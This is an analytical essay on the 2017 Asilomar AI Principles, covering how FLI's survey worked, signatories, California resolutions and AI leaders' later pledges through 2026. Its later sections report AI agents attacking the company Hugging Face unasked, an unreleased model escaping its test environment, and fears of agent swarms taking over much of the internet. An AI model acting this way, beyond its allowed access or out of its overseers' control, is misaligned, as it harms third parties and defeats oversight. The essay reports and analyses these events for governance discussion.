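The recordings show what particular people were willing to say in public. The list of principles is the best evidence of what the attendees thought as a group, because FLI surveyed all of them and kept only the principles that nine in ten supported. How strong this evidence is depends on how FLI ran the survey and how much people conceded by agreeing.

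### From a long list to a final survey

FLI's organisers began by reading existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiling a long list of views on how to manage it. FLI says they then looked for overlaps and simplifications until they had a set of draft principles. Patrick Lin, the philosopher who doubted that there was an AI community, told Conn that he supported the list because of this step. Stanford, the engineering association IEEE and the White House had already issued their own principles, and he thought another independent set would be less useful than a consolidated one. He called FLI's work "something like a meta-analysis", which is a little generous, since FLI was pooling opinions rather than measurements.

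The organisers next surveyed the people who were coming, asked for improvements and additions, and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised list. They proposed several new principles and reworded others, in several cases producing competing versions of the same principle. FLI then surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle. Each of the 23 principles in the final list had at least 90% support.

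Attendees therefore had a real influence on the text, though FLI chose what they started from. Some tables used that influence more carefully than others. After comparing notes with friends from other tables, Alexander reported on Slate Star Codex that some people rolled their eyes at the project while others became very emotionally invested. At his own table, the Harvard professor explained the moral idea behind each suggestion, encouraged debate, and led everyone to "what seemed in hindsight the obviously correct answer". Alexander meant this as praise, but a table's agreement is weaker evidence when a gifted moderator has led it to an answer than when eight people have reached the same answer separately.

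Alexander thought most of the principles were platitudes and found the debate hilarious. He compared the debaters to people in a sensory deprivation tank, who start to hallucinate because they have so little to sense. A general principle may give people so little to object to that they imagine what it would mean in practice and argue about that instead.

In a related complaint, Lin told Gizmodo that people at Asilomar talked a lot about aligning AI with human values but said little about what those values were. Comments by two people who signed the principle on value alignment differ on whose values those should be. Anca Dragan, the Berkeley roboticist, said people must tell robots to optimise for "the world we actually want". Francesca Rossi of IBM wanted the principle to cover machines that work closely with a person, so that the person can be sure the machine's values are "aligned to that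 person". An assistant that helps its owner hide income from the tax office would meet Rossi's standard but probably not Dragan's.

### What 90% support amounts to

Suppose 100 people vote and exactly ten reject each principle, which makes 230 rejections across the 23 principles. If the rejections are spread evenly, 70 people reject two principles and 30 reject three, so nobody accepts the whole list. At the other extreme, the same ten people reject every principle and the other 90 accept all 23.

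In a case between these extremes, the rejections are independent, so a person's view of one principle doesn't help predict her view of another. Her chance of accepting all 23 is then 0.9²³, or about 9%. The table repeats the calculation for higher levels of support, since 90% was only the minimum.

| Support for each principle | Rejections among 100 people | Fewest who could accept all 23 | Number accepting all 23 if rejections are independent | Most who could accept all 23 |
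|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 230 | 0 | 9 | 90 |
| 95% | 115 | 0 | 31 | 95 |
| 99% | 23 | 77 | 79 | 99 |

In practice, rejections were probably not independent. Someone who thought superintelligence was a fantasy would have had reason to dislike several of the last five principles, and when rejections cluster like this, more people accept all 23 than if rejections were independent. Still, FLI claims only that at least 90% supported each principle, which does not mean that at least 90% supported all of them.

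Among 100 people, at least half must have accepted all five longer-term principles, because those five can have had at most 50 rejections in total. This is substantial agreement for a meeting that included well-known sceptics.

FLI does not appear to have published the support for each principle or the number of people who answered either survey. If only 100 of the roughly 155 attendees answered and 90 of them said yes, supporters would make up 90% of respondents but only 58% of attendees. FLI's phrase, 90% "of the conference participants", rules this out if the organisers meant it literally.

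The exact question is also missing, and published descriptions of it differ. FLI refers to support for a principle, Gizmodo refers to agreement with it, and Grebey writes in *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk Endorse 23 Principles for A.I* that the experts had to agree on its inclusion. A person could easily think the list should cover autonomous weapons without much liking the proposed wording.

The list of failed drafts is probably the most useful missing information. If all 155 people voted, sixteen opponents were enough to block any draft. Suppose one group proposed that laboratories delay a launch until outsiders had tested the system, and another proposed that laboratories cooperate on safety. If the first draft got 75% and the second 96%, only the second would survive, although three-quarters of the voters were ready to go further. A high threshold favours general wording even if nobody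 intends it, so the vagueness of the final list is poor evidence that the attendees' views were vague.

Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, defended the vagueness. The first principle makes "beneficial intelligence" the goal of research, as opposed to "undirected intelligence", and he told Gizmodo, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways." He wanted developers to think about the consequences of their tools. Blue and Hogan object that the contrast doesn't work, because undirected research can be beneficial and directed research can do harm. Aguirre's defence is reasonable if the list was meant to start a discussion. But people who interpret a principle differently may be supporting different things, which makes the 90% less useful as a measure of agreement.

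### What a signer accepts

Most of the principles use "should". Only three use the stronger "must", and two of those, on catastrophic risks and on self-improving systems, are in the longer-term group and concern systems that nobody had yet built.

Race Avoidance, the fifth principle, reads in full: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Despite its title, the principle allows laboratories to compete as hard as they like if none lets its safety standards slip. In January 2017 the field had no agreed standards for advanced AI. On the panel, Hassabis suggested more specifically that developers might spend three years verifying their systems. Lin agreed with the aim but asked how anyone would get rivals to cooperate. He proposed building a common culture first, which he expected to be hard in such a fragmented field. Aguirre pointed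 to the Partnership on AI, an industry group, and hoped that the benefits of membership would outweigh what companies lost by sharing information.

At least nine in ten attendees agreed to the nineteenth principle, Capability Caution, which states that without a consensus "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits" on what AI will be able to do. This rules out strong assumptions that AI will stop short of some level, but not that it won't, and it doesn't address timing. LeCun and Bengio had given talks about unsolved problems without claiming that anything was permanently out of reach, so they could accept the principle without contradicting their talks.

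Dan Weld, the computer scientist who signed with reservations, said that as a scientist he opposed unjustified assumptions about anything, "so of course I agree". But he worried that the principle hinted at imminent superhuman AI, and he wanted attention to go to nearer problems, such as the need for guaranteed health care, education and a basic income as jobs disappear. His worry was reasonable, because others read ideas into the principle that were not in the wording he signed. Gizmodo paraphrased it as a warning to "never, ever, underestimate the power of artificial superintelligence". Bill Hibbard, in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, took this principle and the next to describe the "unlimited potential" of AI.

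Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, signed for nearly the opposite reason. Cryptographers assume the worst case by default, and he wanted people in AI safety to do the same by assuming that AI "will become maximally capable" and preparing for it. He said that if they turned out to be wrong, they would still be in great shape. Maximal capability is a strong assumption, but he made it for planning, not as a forecast.

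His argument works if preparation takes few resources. A cryptographer who guards against an unrealistically powerful attacker usually needs some extra computing. Preparing for superintelligence takes researchers' time and public attention, which Weld wanted for other problems. The two men therefore disagreed about what the field should do next, but FLI could count both as supporters because the principle doesn't cover that question.

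The twentieth principle, Importance, states that advanced AI could bring about "a profound change" in the history of life, and that people should plan for and manage it with "commensurate care and resources". Rejecting the first part would mean claiming that such a change was impossible. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who spoke on the ethics panel, would have gone further, because she expected profound change well before AI was "advanced". Blue and Hogan point out that FLI quoted this principle in March 2023 when it called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. A pause may follow from the principle, given certain beliefs about the risk, but the attendees had not voted on one.

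The twenty-first principle, Risks, is the most direct of the six about danger. It covers "catastrophic or existential risks" (existential risks threaten humanity's survival or future) and requires efforts "commensurate with their expected impact". People usually calculate expected impact by multiplying the damage by its probability. Lin gave the example of a catastrophe that would affect everyone on Earth but had a probability of 0.000001%, or one in 100 million. The world had about 7.5 billion people in 2017, so the expected loss is 75 lives. At a probability of 10%, it is 750 million. Two signers with these estimates can therefore make efforts that differ by a factor of ten million and both claim to comply.

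Lin worried about the opposite problem, that an enormous loss would outweigh its tiny probability. This happens if the calculation includes future generations. If 100 trillion people might otherwise live, his one chance in 100 million means an expected loss of a million lives instead of 75. Signers of the principle commit to a method but not to the numbers to put into it, and the sceptics and the worried disagreed mostly about those numbers.

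The twenty-second principle, Recursive Self-Improvement, requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could lead to rapid growth. A sceptic who thought nobody would ever build such a system could sign without giving anything up. Because the principle covers only systems "designed" to improve themselves, it excludes a system that does so without anyone having planned it and, arguably, a laboratory whose staff use each system to help build the next. People who expected a slow takeoff could also sign, since they could say that the condition about rapid growth didn't apply.

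Common Good, the last of the six, is the only one that contains a prohibition. Under it, people should develop superintelligence "only" in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, and for all humanity "rather than one state or organization". Lin thought it might be the most ambitious principle on the list, and expected everyone to say that their own ethics were the best. The principle doesn't prevent one organisation from building or owning a superintelligence, as long as the benefit is for everybody. Bostrom's careful leader with a lead of several months and Musk's world in which anyone can have access can both meet that condition, so the principle doesn't settle their disagreement on the panel.

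The panellists had often avoided naming who should act, and the principles mostly don't name anyone either. Race Avoidance is addressed to development teams, and Capability Caution to "we". The other four state what should happen to AI, or to its risks, but not who is responsible for it.

Hibbard's own objection was that the list's two principles on transparency were much too narrow. They cover cases where AI causes harm and cases where it helps to decide a legal matter, but he thought many actions of an advanced system would be too complex and subtle for people to perceive. People who haven't noticed a harm have little use for a right to know why a system caused it.

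### FLI's revised account

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has changed the text of its page about the drafting, which is still dated 18 January 2017. FLI's newsletter of 2 February 2017 quoted a passage in which the organisers called the conference "extraordinarily inspiring" and hoped the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals". Grebey copied another passage, in which FLI described the list as "by no means comprehensive" and "certainly open to differing interpretations". Neither passage is on the current page, where FLI instead calls the principles "one of the most influential sets of governance principles".

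The organisers' 2017 account was warmer about the meeting and more modest about the list of principles than the current version. It said the meeting had given them a sense of a "huge responsibility and opportunity" to shape a major change for the best. The current version drops "huge" and presents that sense as part of the background to the meeting.

This looks like ordinary website editing, since FLI left the newsletter online for anyone to compare. But it affects how far historians can rely on the page. The statement that the purpose was to discern a shared vision for AI, "should it exist", is on the page today, but neither the newsletter nor Grebey quotes it. It may be original or a later description of what the organisers had wanted, and only an archived copy from 2017 could show which.

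The Future of Life Institute's signing page gives the letter's publication date as 11 August 2017, although people were already signing it in January. The August date probably records a change to the website, and citing it dates the principles about seven months too late.

### Who signed

Grebey's early count was 892 AI and robotics researchers and 1,445 others. A later count comes from a California legislative resolution, reproduced in CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023). The table lists both with the undated count from FLI's page.

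| Count | AI and robotics researchers | Others | Researchers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grebey, early 2017 | 892 | 1,445 | 38% |
| FLI's undated tally | 1,200 | 2,342 | 34% |
| California resolution, June 2023 | 1,797 | 3,923 | 31% |

The list spread faster outside the field than within it. The 2023 signature figures add up to 5,720, the same number FLI's counter shows today. Either nobody has signed for more than three years or FLI has stopped counting, though the page still invites signatures.

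Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) names Hassabis, Musk, Kurzweil and Russell as signatories, and Gizmodo adds Tallinn, so at least five of the nine superintelligence panellists signed the principles. The other four may also have signed, since both sources name only a selection. At least five of the eight people on the human-level AI panel signed: Hassabis, Bengio, Dragan, Guru Banavar of IBM and Tom Gruber of Apple. LeCun probably did too, since Kevin Kiley, a California assemblyman, told Techwire that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple were signatories, and LeCun was directing Facebook's AI research when the list came out.

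The interviews that FLI published with signers suggest that they had varied reasons for signing. Bengio chose to talk about shared prosperity, which he considered central to safety because people in a violent and unequal society are more likely to misuse AI. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, was worried about weapons that armies were already developing, because he thought their AI was "stupid" and could not tell soldiers from civilians. Stefano Ermon of Stanford, who was on the technical research panel, didn't want his techniques to be used in weapons. All three signed the same list as Yampolskiy but did not share his main concern.

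### California's resolutions

In April 2018, Kiley introduced a concurrent resolution supporting the principles. Such resolutions express the opinion of both houses without making law. Plural Policy's *Relative to the 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists 73 sponsors and records that the Assembly passed the resolution on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August. In the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the members expressed support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and related public policy.

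Kiley's explanation relied heavily on who had signed. He told Techwire that AI would shake the foundations of almost every policy area, and cited the company heads, Musk and Stephen Hawking as endorsers. Experts had found the list easy to sign, and their signatures then became a reason for legislators to support it. The legislators' reasons sometimes differed from FLI's. In the announcement of the vote, Kiley said the principles would help reinforce "California's competitive edge", while Jessica Cussins of FLI wanted new norms to "counteract dangerous race dynamics".

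A second assemblyman, Josh Hoover, introduced an almost identical resolution in June 2023. In the analysis for legislators, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), Julie Salley recommended the principles as a help in making policy on matters such as facial recognition and licence-plate readers, but acknowledged that they were not legally binding. She wrote that the resolution did "not speak specifically to the existential threat" described in a recent public statement on extinction from AI, although she had reprinted all 23 principles a few pages earlier, including the one that names existential risks. Her job was to read the text closely, so if she could overlook this, a vote for the whole list is weak evidence that legislators endorsed each part of it.

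The Assembly passed the resolution by 74 votes to none in August 2023. The Senate sent it to its judiciary committee, where it died, according to CalMatters. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, wrongly lists it as enacted. Legislators had already held back two bills with practical consequences that year, according to the committee's analysis. One would have created a state office of artificial intelligence, and the other dealt with automated decision tools.

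### The Asilomar principles of 2026

In April 2026, a different group produced another set of Asilomar principles, on the use of AI in nuclear and biological security. More than 100 experts discussed the subject over two days but did not vote on the text. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) states that the conference's secretariat adopted the seven principles "on the basis of" those discussions.

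All seven use "must" in their headings, and some are much more specific than anything FLI's attendees approved. Under them, AI systems must not initiate or authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and human decision-makers must be able to override AI systems even under severe time pressure. Developers should assess new capabilities before release and support stronger oversight as the risks grow. The secretariat also calls AI companies "geopolitical actors" and wants their legal and financial obligations to reflect the priority of preventing extinction.

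The method may explain part of the difference, because a secretariat can keep a sentence that a tenth of the participants dislike. But the 2026 list also had a narrower subject and was written with nine more years of AI development to learn from. Each 2017 principle had at least 90% support, however people interpreted it, but readers of the 2026 list can't tell whether ninety experts or twenty backed the sentence about companies' obligations.

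Berke and colleagues call their text the first statement of an ongoing process and leave it open to refinement. Gizmodo noted in 2017 that FLI had made no provision for updating its principles. FLI's page still has the wording that Grebey printed that year.

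## What the speakers later said and did

The speakers' later conduct can show whether those who agreed in 2017 that safety mattered went on to act as if it did. It is a weak test of their sincerity, because everyone has since had new evidence from large language models, and several speakers took jobs that gave them new duties to investors and staff. Nor can it show that anyone broke a promise, because in the published accounts of the superintelligence panel, no speaker promises anything on behalf of his own organisation.

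Building a competing laboratory is weak evidence that a speaker was insincere in 2017, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose he was equally likely to have been sincere or putting on a show. If 80% of sincere people in his position would go on to build one, and 95% of insincere people would, learning that he did lowers the chance that he was sincere only from 50% to 46%. A sacrifice is more informative. If 20% of sincere people would delay a profitable product when nobody forced them to, and only 5% of insincere people would, a delay raises the chance from 50% to 80%. That assumes the delay really was a sacrifice and had no other motive.

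### Three statements and a bill

FLI's open letter of March 2023 called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. FLI's 2025 statement called for a conditional ban on developing superintelligence. The table lists who signed each statement when it appeared.

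| Speaker | Pause letter, 2023 | Extinction statement, 2023 | Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Laboratory founded or led since 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | No | Yes | No | DeepMind, later Google DeepMind |
| Musk | Yes | No | No | xAI, from 2023 |
| Amodei | No | Yes | No | Anthropic, from 2021 |
| Altman | No | Yes | No | OpenAI, as chief executive from 2019 |
| LeCun | No | No | No | Meta's AI research until 2025, then a start-up |
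| Bengio | Yes | Yes | Yes | LawZero, a nonprofit, from 2025 |

Hassabis, Amodei and Altman signed the statement that required nothing specific of them, but not the two that would have stopped some of their work. This is consistent with wanting credit for concern without limiting their work, or with believing that the danger was real but a halt was unworkable.

A Californian bill, SB 1047, was a harder test in 2024 because it would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and made them liable for catastrophic harm. Musk wrote that the state should probably pass it, even though it would have covered his own company, xAI. Bengio supported it. Anthropic won amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and LeCun objected to it, some of them arguing that such rules should be federal. The governor vetoed the bill.

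### Hassabis

When Hassabis discussed AGI with Amodei at Davos in January 2026, he still wanted the coordination he had asked for in 2017. In the machine-made transcript published by the World Economic Forum, he says that "maybe it would be good to have a bit of a slightly slower pace", and adds that this would require coordination. He also wanted international minimum standards for deployment. He hedged the request for a slower pace three times in one clause, at least as heavily as anything he said at Asilomar.

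His timeline had changed much more than his proposed remedy. Around 2015 he had said human-level AI was many decades away. At Davos he stood by his estimate of a 50% chance that a system with all human cognitive abilities would exist by the end of the decade. On that timeline, the coordination he had called hard in 2017 was now urgent.

In the same conversation he described Google's recovery in the race. He said his teams had regained the "intensity and focus" of a start-up and were getting used to "shipping our models more and more quickly". Competing hard is consistent with wishing that everyone would agree to slow down, but his belief in a slower pace did not, by itself, slow Google.

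At Stanford he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and asked for "smart regulation" quick enough to keep up, according to McDowell (2026). A month later he published the plan for an American standards body. Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) reports that the industry would pay for the body and the federal government would supervise it, on the model of FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. It would test new models for cyber and biological risks, weak safeguards and signs of deception. Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling a model in the United States.

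This proposal is far more specific than Hassabis's remark in 2017. It also allows less time, because the body would get a model up to 30 days before release, while in 2017 he imagined that verification might take three years. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since he was then talking about systems near superintelligence. Infobae points out that Hassabis did not commit DeepMind to letting inspectors in.

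### Musk

Musk asked in 2017 for access for everyone, a faster link to the brain and, probably, a regulator, and he has acted on all three. He founded Neuralink, and xAI released the weights of its first Grok model in 2024, which let anyone run it. He also supported SB 1047 against his company's interest, which is the best evidence that he meant what he said about regulation.

The pause letter is harder to interpret. Musk incorporated the company that became xAI the same month he signed it. A six-month halt to anything beyond GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI and given a newcomer time to catch up. Musk had been warning about AI since 2014, so he may have signed from conviction, but he gave up nothing by signing. xAI later raised $20 billion in a single round to speed up its infrastructure and AI development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race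 They Started*.

### Amodei before September 2026

Amodei, who had said in 2017 that the risk was much higher if AGI needed little more than scaling, went on to lead Anthropic, which scaled AI systems as fast as almost any other company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) defends this as a "Race to the Top". He argues that if a careful company succeeds, its rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic for one of those practices to say so to the companies they turned down. He admits that a company has more of this influence when it is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

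At Davos he said he preferred Hassabis's longer timetable to his own guess of one or two years. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, told him, "you could just slow down," he answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that they could work it out. Within days Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on his 38-page essay about the "real danger" of civilisation-level damage.

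Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell short, which was the closest thing any of these companies had to a binding promise. In February, a new version of the policy dropped that pledge, Semafor reported, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

One can read this as a retreat under commercial pressure, as a company adopting Bostrom's 2017 argument that a developer needs a lead to have time to be careful, or as both. But Bostrom was recommending that people work to give the leader enough time, and a company that writes his condition into its policy also gets to decide whether the condition is met.

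### Altman

Altman was on the panel about law in 2017. Two years earlier he had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and had argued for regulating it. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models. The following year OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which is in tension with that request, though a person can support federal licensing and still object to a state's liability rules.

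In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI also made an early promise to stop competing with and start helping any other project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. This bound a named company to a specific action, a kind of commitment missing from the superintelligence panel. The charter left OpenAI to judge whether a rival qualified, and so far none has qualified.

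### LeCun and Bengio

LeCun's views have changed the least. In 2017 he thought that machines would have the drives people gave them and that the way forward was for them to learn by predicting the world. In 2023 he told the BBC that the fear of AI taking over was "preposterously ridiculous". At the end of 2025 he left Meta to found a company that builds models of the world, because he didn't expect language models to reach human-level intelligence. Giving up a senior post to pursue the research programme on his Asilomar slides is good evidence that he believed in it. It also supports taking his joke about agreeing with Russell "for once" literally.

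Bengio, by contrast, wrote on his 2017 slide that human-level AI was "still far away", then wrote in 2023 that he had cut his estimate from decades or centuries to between five and twenty years. He is the only one of the six to have signed all three statements, and he co-chairs the World Economic Forum's council on AGI. His nonprofit, LawZero, is trying to build an AI that understands and predicts but does not act. He had described such a machine at Asilomar and doubted that people would be content with it. His later conduct is the clearest case of a speaker responding to new evidence. His account of what changed his mind implies that he was not hiding his fears in 2017.

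### The call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 12 September 2026 that companies had to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

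He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, agreed limits on pace among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. The second needed government support because of competition law, which had been an obstacle to the kind of agreement Hassabis described in 2017.

Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. He wrote that the models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying them for alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. This follows from his old preference for experiments on real systems. It is less convincing as a complete answer to the pause letter, because he now also argues that a slowdown would give the public more time to deliberate, and a pause in 2023 would have done the same.

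Three of the other speakers replied within two days:

- Altman agreed, and said that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access.
- Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public.
- Hassabis said that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, and pointed to his own plan.

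Headlines described this as agreement, and it resembles the agreement at Asilomar quite closely. Musk withdrew most of his assent with what he added, because Amodei was asking for slower improvement and Musk did not expect improvement to slow. Altman was the only one to take on a task, while Hassabis endorsed a general direction.

They were all speaking under pressure. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition in July asking the US government to help pace development, according to Hindustan Times, and researchers were resigning in public. Belfield had argued in 2020 that their scarcity gave researchers this sort of power over their employers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported, the day before the essay appeared, that Altman had already raised a joint pause with rivals at a staff meeting. Siddiqui added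 that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company with such a shortage gives up less by pausing a training run.

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a proposed slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

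### What the laboratories did next

OpenAI had acted before the essay. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September it again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) quotes OpenAI as later saying that this pause came at a "real competitive cost". These steps involved the greatest sacrifice of any in the record so far, though they followed failures that OpenAI could hardly have ignored.

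In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute, and it keeps the design of its models off limits. CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers published. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the access fell short of the promise because the companies had trade secrets to protect. Still, in November METR published a finding that was not obviously convenient for Anthropic, that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

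On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities, from November to January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve its successors. He wanted a law requiring every frontier laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

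Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposed that six more generations of Anthropic's models would be enough for self-improvement to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits under the pledge would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days under the law would total 12 to 18 months and might give Amodei the extra "year or two" he had hoped for in September. Both totals overstate the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

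Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises a different objection to the delay in training. No outsider had seen the original date, and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to start. The company had also listed its shares eleven days before the announcement and released new models ten days before that. But the article also says that the October share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned investors that safety measures could reduce revenue. A company risks legal trouble if it makes false statements in a prospectus, so the delay was probably real. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers moved from capabilities to safety and security, while smaller-scale research continued.

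Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As Reece (2026) wrote in *Today's AI safety posts*, Amodei was concerned with how fast AI advances, and OpenAI with how much smarter than people AI should become. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

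OpenAI wanted to set the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. OpenAI promised to publish its own figures. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal sets no initial limit, names no verifier and includes no penalty. OpenAI's chief scientist had admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories.

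### The commitments compared

| When and who | Who has to act | What is promised | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Hassabis | "The most capable" developers | Agreed safety procedures | Nobody named |
| 2017, Race Avoidance principle | Teams developing AI | Cooperation on safety standards | Nobody named |
| July 2026, Hassabis | A US standards body and developers | Tests before release, and a joint slowdown if needed | The body, if it comes to exist |
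| September 2026, Musk | Nobody named | Nothing beyond agreement | Nothing to check |
| October 2026, Anthropic | Anthropic | Evaluators with employee-like access | METR, subject to redactions |
| November 2026, Anthropic | Anthropic | A 14-day wait and a later training run | METR, as far as its access allows |
| November 2026, OpenAI | OpenAI, then all laboratories | Published perplexity, then agreed limits | Nobody named |

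One can argue that the speakers' views have changed little, because the main ideas were all raised at Asilomar and each laboratory head still makes any large slowdown conditional on what others do. In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and Anthropic gave up its firmest pledge in the same year that it asked the industry to slow down. On this view, the speakers always believed that a race was dangerous and that none of them could leave it, and nine years of growth only made the second belief harder to question.

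The case for a real change rests on the rows that name Anthropic. In 2017 nobody said which company would do what, for how long, or who would monitor it. By late 2026 Anthropic had specified 14 days, moved a training run and let in outsiders who could publish what they found. A critic might call 14 days absurd, but the figure is specific enough to criticise. The speakers also had much more to lose than in 2017, when most of them had no product to delay.

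The change is therefore real in form but still small. It is also uneven, since Musk's reply in September was vaguer than his request for a regulator nine years before. Much of the change, including the laboratories' pause and Amodei's essay, came after the scare of AI agents attacking a real company, so one can't tell from the record how much the speakers would have done because of what they had agreed at Asilomar alone.
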